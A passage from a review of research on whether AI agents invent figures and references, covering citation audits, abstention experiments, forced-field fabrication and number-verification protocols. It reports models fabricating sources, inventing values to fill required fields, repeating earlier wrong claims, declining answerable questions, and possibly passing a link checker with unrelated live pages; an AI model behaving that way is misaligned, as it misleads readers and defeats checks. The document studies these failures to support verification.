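The comparison covers only 40 responses on one topic, all judged by one person. If the tools were equally reliable, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test on 2 of 15 against 10 of 25). The counts are also slightly uncertain, because the paper lists only 10 responses for ChatGPT in its methods section but for Gemini in its results section.

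The tools differ in much more than their citations, and this is the main difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove. They run on different models. NotebookLM and ChatGPT retrieve passages from the documents, while Gemini had all of the text in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects, though they still credit NotebookLM's citations with part of its advantage.

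Most of the errors in the study were mistakes such as describing a document's purpose or audience without any basis in the text, or stating a senator's opinion as fact, rather than invented numbers. The study is therefore weak evidence about figures, even if the citations did help.

#### Whether the source supports the claim

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested support on a larger scale. They put 303 questions to nine public systems and split each answer into statements. For every statement *i* and listed source *j*, they recorded two values. The first, *c*ᵢⱼ, is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it does not. The second, *s*ᵢⱼ, is 1 if the text of the source supports the statement. Then

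Citation accuracy = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ *c*ᵢⱼ

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source. As in the FINDER test, it ignores statements that have no citation, so a second measure is also necessary. That measure, unsupported statements, is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, cited or not.

The table gives results from August 2025 for the five deep research systems and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

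| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

All six systems attach citations to their answers, so citations clearly don't guarantee that an answer's statements are supported. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer, three times as many as GPT-5 Deep Research, yet three-quarters of its relevant statements were unsupported. FINDER's low citation scores are further evidence of this.

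The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model decided whether each source supported each statement, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with human annotators' (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 examples). About 15 per cent of the cited pages would not open, often because of a paywall, so a statement that relied on one could count as unsupported. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 per cent, ten points lower than the figure in its table.

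Perplexity's 97.5 per cent is also hard to reconcile with its other results. Its answers averaged 30 statements and about 6 citations, and 58 per cent of the citations, or three or four per answer, were accurate. Every accurate citation supports a statement, but the remaining figures leave only about 0.2 relevant statements per answer with any support. Nearly all the accurate citations would therefore have to belong to statements that the audit had set aside as irrelevant.

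#### Whether the page exists

Retrieval does not guarantee that a cited page exists either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They searched for each address that did not load in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of addresses did not load, and 3 to 13 per cent were classed as hallucinated. Some of the addresses classed as hallucinated may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved.

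Of the two deep research agents in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave 113 addresses per question and had the highest hallucination rate, 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's agent gave 41 and had a rate of 3.5 per cent. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were to pages that had once existed, as one would expect if it had searched the web. By contrast, when addresses from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models failed to load, the archive had no copy of any of them.

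These rates are much lower than those for references written from memory, although a web address and a scholarly reference are not quite comparable. When a model uses retrieval, its citations more often fail because the source doesn't support the claim than because the source doesn't exist.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool that checks whether a web address works, so they could correct their own answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact figure for GPT-5.1 is unclear, because a second count in the paper puts hallucinated addresses in its final answers at 1.8 per cent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent, mainly because websites blocked it or charged for access. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing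 addresses that it had just flagged, sometimes for 14 rounds.

This is good evidence that software can at least check whether references exist. But the 83-line tool confirms only that a page loads, so a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a live page on a different subject.

#### Which figures get a citation

Neither audit reports whether the numbers in answers match those in the cited sources. A careful judge in DeepTRACE should reject a source that gives 0.15 hours where the answer says 0.2, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do not report results for numerical statements separately. The audit of web addresses did not compare claims with what the pages said.

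A general instruction to cite sources also leaves the model to decide which statements need a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed people and 11 models pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. People chose sentences containing numbers 61.9 per cent of the time, and all 11 models chose them less often. GPT-5 (61.6 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4 (61.0) came close to the human rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them 55.8 per cent of the time and Mistral Small only 48.0. With weaker models, an instruction to cite every figure is probably safer than an instruction to cite sources, though Ando and Harada did not test that wording.

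### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the instruction to cite and counted the unsupported numbers. Zhao and colleagues asked for references in all five of their conditions. Hagar and colleagues compared whole products. Hirsch and colleagues changed their orchestrator's notes along with its instructions, so their result cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

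The experiment would not be difficult. One model would answer the same questions from the same documents twice, and the only change to the second prompt would be an added sentence requiring a source for every figure. Some questions would call for a figure missing from the documents, to see whether the model supplies one anyway. Checkers would then trace every number and count how many the model had sourced correctly, omitted, left unsourced or given a false reference. The requirement would be worth having even without a checker if it mostly led the model to omit figures or cite real sources, but if it mostly produced false references, it would be useful only if someone checked them.

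### What readers make of citations

Published reports suggest that often nobody checks the citations. KPMG's withdrawn study of agentic AI had 45 citations, and by GPTZero's count only 5 correctly pointed to their source. Some of the other 40 may be real documents cited with the wrong title or address. But with so few correct, checking almost any part of the list for a few minutes would have revealed a problem.

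Academic reviewers also miss invalid references. Xu and colleagues examined papers from leading conferences and found at least one invalid reference in 1.07 per cent of them. The rate was 1.61 per cent in 2025, up from an average of 0.89 per cent in the previous five years. Some of these errors predate chatbots, and people make them too. The same team surveyed 94 researchers, and 76.7 per cent of those who review papers said they did not check references thoroughly.

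Readers of chatbot answers check even less. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the links were relevant search results, and for others they came at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

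Both relevant and random citations raised trust, though random ones raised it less. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 per cent. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but people may look more closely at answers they already doubt, so this does not prove that checking lowers trust.

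A much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), found that references made people trust AI-written search results more and made them more willing to share the results. Invalid references had as much effect as valid ones. Li and Aral showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults search results on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some people saw the results without references, and others saw them with references that were either valid or else broken, invalid or hallucinated.

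The two experiments disagree about whether the quality of a reference matters, perhaps because they used different kinds of bad reference. A link taken from someone else's unrelated question may look out of place as soon as the reader sees the address, while a hallucinated reference usually looks right. Li and Aral's result is therefore the better guide to what happens when a model makes up a source for a number, although neither team tested numbers specifically.

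*Search Arena* (2025) found the same pattern when people chose between two answers from search-equipped models. In its statistical model, each supporting citation added 0.29 to an answer's score, and each irrelevant one added 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Citations were not randomly assigned, so answers with more of them may also have been better in other ways.

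Developers use preferences like these to train and rank models, which could teach a model to add references whether or not they support its claims. Replacing the human voters with model judges may not help. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that four model judges, which could not open the sources, favoured answers with more diverse citations by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, a stronger preference than people showed. The judges did not simply favour answers with more citations, and one, Skywork, was 12.8 points less likely to choose them.

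A citation requirement gives checkers a source to look up, but it also makes readers who don't check more inclined to believe the figure. Suppose 100 reports each contain an invented figure with an invented reference, and readers check one reference in ten. They will find about 10 of the invented figures, and the other 90 will look better supported than if the model had cited nothing. If the firm producing the reports checks every reference before release, it will find nearly all 100.

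Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed where the model was more or less certain. The highlighting lowered trust, whether it marked only the doubtful passages or the confident ones as well. So a company that wants people to trust its product has a commercial reason to add references and to leave out any sign of doubt, including the answer "could not verify".

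## What permission to answer "could not verify" changes

An agent may invent fewer figures if its instructions let it leave gaps. In one experiment, adding one sentence that allowed the model to report no evidence removed almost all the invented evidence. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, gave GPT-5 a letter from AD 659 in which the caliph Ali ibn Abi Talib advises his governor of Egypt, and asked for evidence that the letter advocates bicameralism, the division of a parliament into two chambers. The letter contains none. Half the prompts asked for 0 to 10 pieces of evidence and half for 1 to 10, and half of each kind also included the sentence "Or, you can say: 'There is no evidence for that!'" They ran each of the four versions 50 times.

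| Pieces of evidence requested | Average number given, without the sentence | Average number given, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |

The average of 0.16 comes from one run that listed eight items. In the other 49 runs, GPT-5 said there was no evidence, even though the prompt asked for at least one piece. Permission had to be explicit to work. A range that began at zero already allowed an empty list, but GPT-5 still gave five items on average.

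Abstaining was always correct here, so a model that answered "There is no evidence" to every question would have had a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether permission also makes models abstain when the evidence exists. The added sentence also stated the right answer, so it may have worked partly as a hint. A second letter that did discuss two chambers would have helped to separate these effects. The paper is an early conference draft, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh also report similar behaviour in all four leading models they tried.

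### Forms with no place for "unknown"

Software often collects a model's answers in a form with fixed fields, which may have no place for "could not verify". In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what thirteen models do in that case. Each item was a social media post with its number of likes and replies (for example, 12,400 and 870) but without the text of any reply. The models had to report how people were reacting, so any concrete answer was invented.

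The question and the post stayed the same across three answer formats. In the first, the model wrote a few sentences. In the second, it filled in a form where every field accepted an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null, meaning an empty field. The third was a form with no escape value that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

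| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
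| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction once in 40 trials in prose and never when it had an escape value, but it did so all 40 times when the fields were required. It reported, for instance, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen. (With 40 trials, the true rate behind a result of 100 per cent could be as low as 91 per cent.)

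The nine open-weight models made little use of the escape value. Gemma 4 26B sometimes used it, but the other eight still invented a reaction in at least 92 per cent of trials. Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 E4B invented reactions more often when given the escape value than when answering in prose. A company that adds "insufficient evidence" to its forms therefore has to check whether its own model uses it.

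The low rates for two Claude models in the last column come mainly from refusals. Haiku answered all 40 required forms with a prose explanation of why it could not fill them in, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. These answers are honest, but a program that expects a form can't read them and may report an error. Model size does not explain which models refuse, since Sonnet, which is between the other two in size, filled in the form and invented a reaction 90 per cent of the time.

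Usman then repeated the test with 20 customer support tickets. Each ticket gave details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in the first two formats and something in every required form. Its answers differed by field:

| Required field | Forms with an invented entry |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment, from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
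| List of main complaints | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation, as free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the free-text field. The fixed list had no equivalent option, so the model chose an emotion, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts.

No Claude model invented anything about the tickets in any format, so Sonnet's 90 per cent on the social media posts does not hold for a different task. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose. Opus returned its own small form with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program can at least read. As a control, Usman supplied the missing transcripts, and all four commercial models then filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. Their refusals were therefore due to the missing evidence, not general caution.

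#### Instructions and enforced formats

A prompt can ask for a form but cannot stop a model from answering in prose, so Usman also tested five open models with software that blocks every token the form does not allow. They invented a reaction in 98 to 100 per cent of trials without an escape value and in 100 per cent with one. In about 200 trials with the escape value, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, so at least some of them could produce it. Usman concludes that the models don't use it where they would have to give up an answer. The counts don't show this, because a post may offer more clues to a likely sentiment than to a level of controversy.

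Prompt instructions did not reliably solve the problem either. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment, and to say so when there were no reactions to read, cut inventions in prose from 39 to 4 per cent. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It reduced Phi-4's rate from 100 per cent to zero, and Opus rarely invented a reaction with or without it. This part of the study had only 10 trials per model, so a measured rate of 100 per cent could really be as low as 72 per cent. But a team that writes good instructions and then adds a form with required fields may lose much of the benefit without noticing.

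*PhantomFill* is the work of one independent researcher and used small samples, artificial posts and tickets, and only English text. A second model judged the prose answers, though ordinary code scored the forms. Usman reached the commercial models through their developers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. None of the fields asked for a quantity, and the invented answers were sentiments, themes and quotations.

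### When the missing value is a number

A required number probably works like a required category because neither has room for a caveat, though this is an inference. GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the free-text field, but the library's costing tool accepts only a number for the minutes per loan, so the model can't write "not in the staff handbook" there. The comparison is imperfect, since a category such as "mixed" may seem a safer guess than any particular number. A researcher could test the inference by replacing the sentiment field with one for the number of critical replies.

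If the inference is right, every numeric field needs a value that means "could not verify", and null is safer than 0 or −1, which a formula would treat as data. The program also has to stop when it reaches a null, or it may count the null as zero, as spreadsheets do with empty cells.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on missing numbers. The researchers gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems with missing information or other defects. They told the models to add no assumptions and, if a problem seemed unsolvable, to reply "I don't know" and give a reason. The models abstained only 17 to 54 per cent of the time on problems adapted from mathematics competitions and similar collections, and 31 to 82 per cent of the time on simpler word problems.

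In one failure, a model had to work out how much a customer would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement. It invented a handling charge of $9.99, which the problem did not mention, and used it to calculate the saving. Some of the test's problems were made by deleting information from published ones, so the model may have been recalling a charge from the original. In other failures, the model invented nothing but went back and forth over the defect in the problem until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens.

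So explicit permission and a warning against assumptions were often not enough for these models, even though their hidden states contained signs that a problem had no solution. All five models are small and more than a year old. GPT-5 did much better with the letter, but it is also easier to notice that a seventh-century text doesn't mention a parliament than to notice a missing charge.

### What abstaining costs

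A model with permission to abstain may also decline questions it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues report an example in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2026). They gave three smaller commercial models 1,000 logic problems whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation".

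They then removed the option and asked the models the declined problems again. The models answered about 66 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models can answer these problems but deny it. A more modest conclusion also fits. If a model can solve a share *k* of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66

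which gives *k* = 0.32. On this assumption, the models declined about one problem they could solve for every two they could not.

How much that matters depends on the penalty for an error. Under the rule described earlier, answering a question with a 66 per cent chance of being right gains 0.32 points on average if the penalty is 1 point, but loses 0.36 points if the penalty is 3.

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word had almost the same effect, so having a third option seems to matter more than its wording. One model chose "Cerulean" and wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The models picked "Unknown" much more often for problems that had no answer, which shows they were not choosing it at random. Adding the option to multiple-choice questions that already had four answers lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points. In the Gemma family, the larger instruction-trained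 models abstained less than the smaller ones.

Models abstained more often on problems that required more reasoning steps. In an analysis, this could most affect figures that have to be calculated. The library's annual report does not print 400 loans a day, so an agent that is allowed to abstain might write "not in the source" instead of dividing the loans by the opening days. None of these studies tested that case, but an instruction that permits abstention could cover it by asking the agent to try a calculation first.

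#### Recent models

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on ArcticAbstain, a benchmark that measures both kinds of mistake. They wrote 194 questions about findings in Arctic science, each in two versions. One version offered the correct answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only right choice. Each model answered both versions three times, without seeing the research papers behind the questions.

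| Model | Abstained, correct answer offered | Abstained, correct answer removed | Right when it chose an answer, correct answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
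| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

The last column is approximate and is calculated from the published rates. A model's overall score is the average of how often it chose the correct answer when that answer was on offer and how often it abstained when it was not. ChatGPT Astra scored 54.1 per cent overall and abstained on 74.1 per cent of the questions with no correct answer on offer, so it answered 2 × 54.1 − 74.1, or 34.1 per cent, of the other questions correctly. It chose an answer to 37.0 per cent of those questions, so about 92 per cent (34.1/37.0) of the answers it chose were correct.

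Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Abstention differed between models by up to 63 points, so it depended far more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available. An experiment in which abstaining is always right, like the one with the letter, would not show this.

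Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the correct answer is on offer, which is severe because a model that has not seen the paper may be unable to recognise the answer. ChatGPT Astra's caution also had the clear benefit of fewer wrong answers. Out of 100 questions with the correct answer on offer, it got about 34 right and 3 wrong and declined 63, while GPT-5.6 Sol got about 58 right and 42 wrong. Sol scores higher when only right answers count, but Astra overtakes it if each wrong answer deducts more than about 0.6 of a point.

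Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the answers marked as correct may be wrong. The benchmark also tests recall, whereas an agent with documents has more evidence to use, and its abstentions may follow that evidence more closely.

### How earlier claims change the answer

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) found this for most of the models they tested. They gave four open models difficult research questions with passages of text. In most conditions, they also put into the conversation a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier without any documents. The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over all versions of the conversation.

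| Model | Related text, no evidence | Some evidence, answer missing | Text containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Three of the models often abstained when the text lacked the answer and very rarely when it was there. Nemotron almost always answered either way.

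The wording of the earlier claim had a large effect. In one version, the conversation gave the wrong answer in the model's own voice, as "The answer is X." When the text had no evidence, this lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points compared with a conversation with no earlier answer. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma had abstained without the claim, it repeated the wrong answer on 160 when the claim was present.

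In another version, the user wrote, "I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it." Abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, and hardly changed for Gemma. Even when the text contained the answer, this pressure lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9 to 82.4 per cent and raised its abstention rate from 0.4 to 8.3 per cent.

The two versions differ in the speaker, the wording and the request to confirm, so Pagadala and colleagues cannot tell which of these caused the difference in results. Some of the extra abstentions may be only refusals to confirm X, which their scoring counted as abstentions. Also, most of the answers were not numbers.

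The effect of a model's own confident claim matters most for agents. An agent that wrote "0.2 hours per ticket" in an early note still has that claim in its working text when it writes the final report. If this study's findings about answers also hold for figures, permission to abstain will help less at that stage than before the agent's first guess.

### Controlling how often a model abstains

A company may want few abstentions in a first draft and many in a cost model used to decide on a purchase. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing abstentions. In abstention training, the developer trains the model itself to decline questions. TruthRL, for example, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In selective answering, the model answers every question,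 and a separate program withholds any answer whose estimated confidence is below a threshold.

The comparison uses two measures. Coverage, *c*, is the share of questions a system answers, and risk, *r*, is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions, so Zhang and colleagues compared methods at equal coverage. They then split the risk into parts:

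*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − *G*_dis × (1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *r*₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers every question. *G*_ans is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of questions it answers. *G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a program withholds 20 of its answers, 15 of which are wrong, 25 errors remain among 80 answers, a risk of 31 per cent. The formula gives the same result: 0.4/0.8 − 0 − 0.75 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.3125. If training also corrected four more answers than it made wrong, 21 errors would remain and the risk would be 26 per cent.

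Zhang and colleagues tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. On average, the original models would have wrongly answered 84 per cent of the questions that TruthRL declined. Selective answering using a confidence estimate, based on how much several answers to the same question differed in meaning, did as well, at 85 per cent. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly, so the training had not made the models better at choosing when to abstain.

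They therefore trained the models only for accuracy and used a separate program to decide when to abstain. When that program estimated confidence from the model's hidden states, the average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at equal coverage. That advantage came entirely from one of the three models, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two. The clearer benefit was control over coverage. A company can change the confidence threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

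For a cost model, the threshold could be stricter for inputs that might reverse the decision than for inputs that hardly affect it. This is untested, because the models answered from memory and the questions were not about analysis. Customers of commercial models normally can't see hidden states, but they can compare repeated answers.

Liu and colleagues used hidden states differently: they monitored them for signs of an unsolvable problem while the model was still reasoning, then steered it towards abstaining. On the harder problems, this raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54 to 78 per cent. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 66.6 to 65.0 per cent, so most of the extra abstentions did not replace correct answers.

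### What a useful "could not verify" contains

In the ticket example, an agent with permission to abstain might write either of these about the time per ticket:

> Hours per ticket: could not verify.

> I could not verify the staff hours spent per ticket. I checked last year's ticket records and the supplier's quotation. The records show when each ticket was opened and closed, but not how long anyone worked on it. Timing 100 tickets would settle the question.

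Both answers are honest, but only the longer one gives the manager something to do next. In it, the agent states what it was looking for, where it looked and what would settle the question. This also lets others check the abstention, since someone who knows that another system records working time can point out that the agent didn't search it.

A model's own explanation is not enough to establish why it could not answer. Liu and colleagues scored reasons separately from abstentions. With their monitoring method, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 74 per cent of the harder unsolvable problems but gave a correct reason on only 62 per cent, so about one in six of these abstentions lacked a correct reason. Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the problem had no answer. The models chose the second explanation 94.6 to 100 per cent of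 the time, although every problem had an answer. An agent may likewise write that the records contain no figure when it has failed to find one.

Software can report where the agent looked by using its search log instead of the model's explanation. The log should show which pages the agent opened as well as what it searched for. In tests with two search agents, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36 to 46 per cent of runs. In the other runs, an agent could truthfully report that it had searched, even though it had never read that passage.

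An empty answer should be recorded separately from "could not verify". When Pagadala and colleagues placed the decisive passage directly in Nemotron's working text, in 19 of 51 runs the agent kept searching until it reached its limit and then returned nothing. A program that recorded these blanks as "could not verify" would report that evidence was missing when the agent already had it.

A blanket refusal also leaves out the parts of the analysis that have sources. If the agent wrote only that it could not estimate the saving without verified data, the manager would not get the ticket count or the annual fee. If it instead said that it could not verify the time per ticket, the manager could still use the rest of the model. The agent could add that, with its estimates for the wage and the share automated, the software pays for itself only if a ticket takes more than 7.5 minutes. The manager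 would then know what to measure and which result would change the decision.

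## Treating uncited figures as unverified

An agent that is allowed to answer "could not verify" still decides when to do so. A stricter rule removes that choice by treating every figure as unverified, whatever the model writes about it, until another program or a person has checked it. In the ticket example, even the 120,000 tickets would be unverified until someone had found the number in the company's records. The rule doesn't remove any figures, so the manager would still see the agent's 0.2 hours per ticket, with its status beside it.

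### Matching a number to a record

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) turns this rule into a protocol for answers drawn from statistical databases. Its main example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024, which the World Bank, where Solatorio works, puts at 5.7 per cent.

When the model requests data, the database returns a claim record for each value. The record holds an identifier, the indicator (such as GDP growth), the country, the year, the value, the unit and details such as the dataset version. The model's instructions require it to put every number it takes from the data inside a tag that names the record. Before the user sees the answer, a separate program compares each tagged number with the value in its record. The application's operator chooses which of four matching rules to allow.

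| Rule | A tagged number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the recorded value | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | The two values agree after rounding to a set number of decimals | 6 for 5.7, in whole numbers |
| Alias | It equals the recorded value after converting a word such as "thousand" | 120 thousand for 120,000 |
| Tolerance | It is close enough, and the text has a word such as "about" | "About $362 billion" for $361,751,145,451.597 |

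Under the tolerance rule, the application sets a fixed amount δ and a proportion ρ. A number passes if it differs from the recorded value *v* by no more than the larger of δ and ρ|*v*|. In the last example, the difference is about $0.25 billion, so the number passes with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent (about $0.36 billion). Data providers can recommend rules for their own figures. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and rounding to one decimal place for economic growth.

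The program labels each number Verified, Flagged, or Bare. A tagged number is Verified if it matches its record and Flagged if it doesn't. A number without a tag is Bare, even if it is correct. If the model rounds 5.7 to 6 and tags it, the 6 is Verified if the application allows rounding to whole numbers and Flagged if it allows rounding only to one decimal.

Whether an answer passes therefore depends heavily on the choice of rule. Solatorio's introduction gives 6 per cent as an example of a wrong answer to the growth question, yet the same answer passes with whole-number rounding. The formula for that rule also rounds both values before comparing them, so a tagged 6.4 would pass against the recorded 5.7, because both round to 6. Rounding only the recorded value and comparing it with the number as displayed would reject 6.4.

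Strict matching rules can flag correct figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69. The program allowed only exact matches, so it put a warning beside a correctly rounded figure. The model also called the figure a projection, although nothing in the record described it as one. The program could not detect this because it compares only the numbers.

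#### What the proofs cover

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol that follow directly from how the program works. The program marks a number as Verified only after finding a matching record, so an invented number with no such record can't be marked. It accepts every correctly tagged number that matches. A missing tag, a tag for a record that doesn't exist, or a failed comparison always leaves the number unverified. Tightening the rules can remove marks but never add them. The program that displays the answer adds the marks, so a model can't produce one by writing a tick or the word "verified".

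The proofs do not establish that the record is true or that it is the right one for the sentence. If the model retrieves the growth figure for 2023, tags it correctly, but writes that it is for 2024, the program still marks the number as Verified. The same happens if the model uses growth per person in a sentence about total growth. The protocol automates the existence and value tests for a citation, but not the support test.

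The protocol also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments produced tags with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures. If a model tags only half of its correct numbers, the other half will have the same Bare label as the ones it made up. The protocol does not yet handle derived figures, though Solatorio proposes having the program recalculate them from tagged inputs.

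### Searching a report's sources for its numbers

Most reports draw on web pages and documents that have no claim records. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for such reports that can run without a language model. Nomad is an agent system that explores a collection of documents for findings nobody has asked about and writes reports on them. To score a report, an ordinary program extracts every number and converts it to a standard form, so that $1.5M becomes 1500000. It then searches the cited sources for each number, starting with the sources cited nearest to it.

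| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, table row or list item | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, when the sentence has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, when the sentence has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section of the report | 0.5 |
| Only in the agent's research history | 0.5 |
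| In another source cited in the section, when the sentence cites the wrong one | 0.4 |
| In another source cited in the report, when the sentence cites the wrong one | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, and the cited pages will not open | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, although the cited pages open, or there is no citation | 0 |

The report's score is the average of the scores for each of its numbers. A wrong citation lowers the score more than a missing one, which makes sense because a wrong citation sends the reader to a source that doesn't contain the figure.

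The two scores of 0.5 let invented inputs earn credit. Suppose the ticket report lists its five inputs and cites sources for only the ticket count and the fee. If the agent's three guesses appear nowhere else, they score 0 and the average is 0.4. If the agent wrote the same guesses in its notes during the research, each scores 0.5 and the average rises to 0.7. An invented number repeated in a later section also scores 0.5 in that section. A correct derived figure, however, may score 0 because no source prints it.

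A number can also match by coincidence. Jia and colleagues give the example of a report that says revenue grew by 15 per cent and cites a source in which the number of users grew by 15 per cent. The more text the program searches, the more often this will happen. Suppose each cited page contains 20 different whole percentages between 1 and 100. A whole percentage chosen at random from that range has a 20 per cent chance of appearing on any one page. With five such pages whose numbers are unrelated, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

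To catch false matches, Jia and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the cited sources supported each claim. They compared Nomad with OpenAI's o3-deep-research and the open-source GPT Researcher on a collection of reports from the United Nations and the World Health Organization (WHO) and a collection of papers on AI agents. Each system wrote 35 reports on each collection. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

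| Collection and score | GPT Researcher | o3-deep-research | Nomad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and WHO reports, numbers found | 34.1 | 65.7 | 60.2 |
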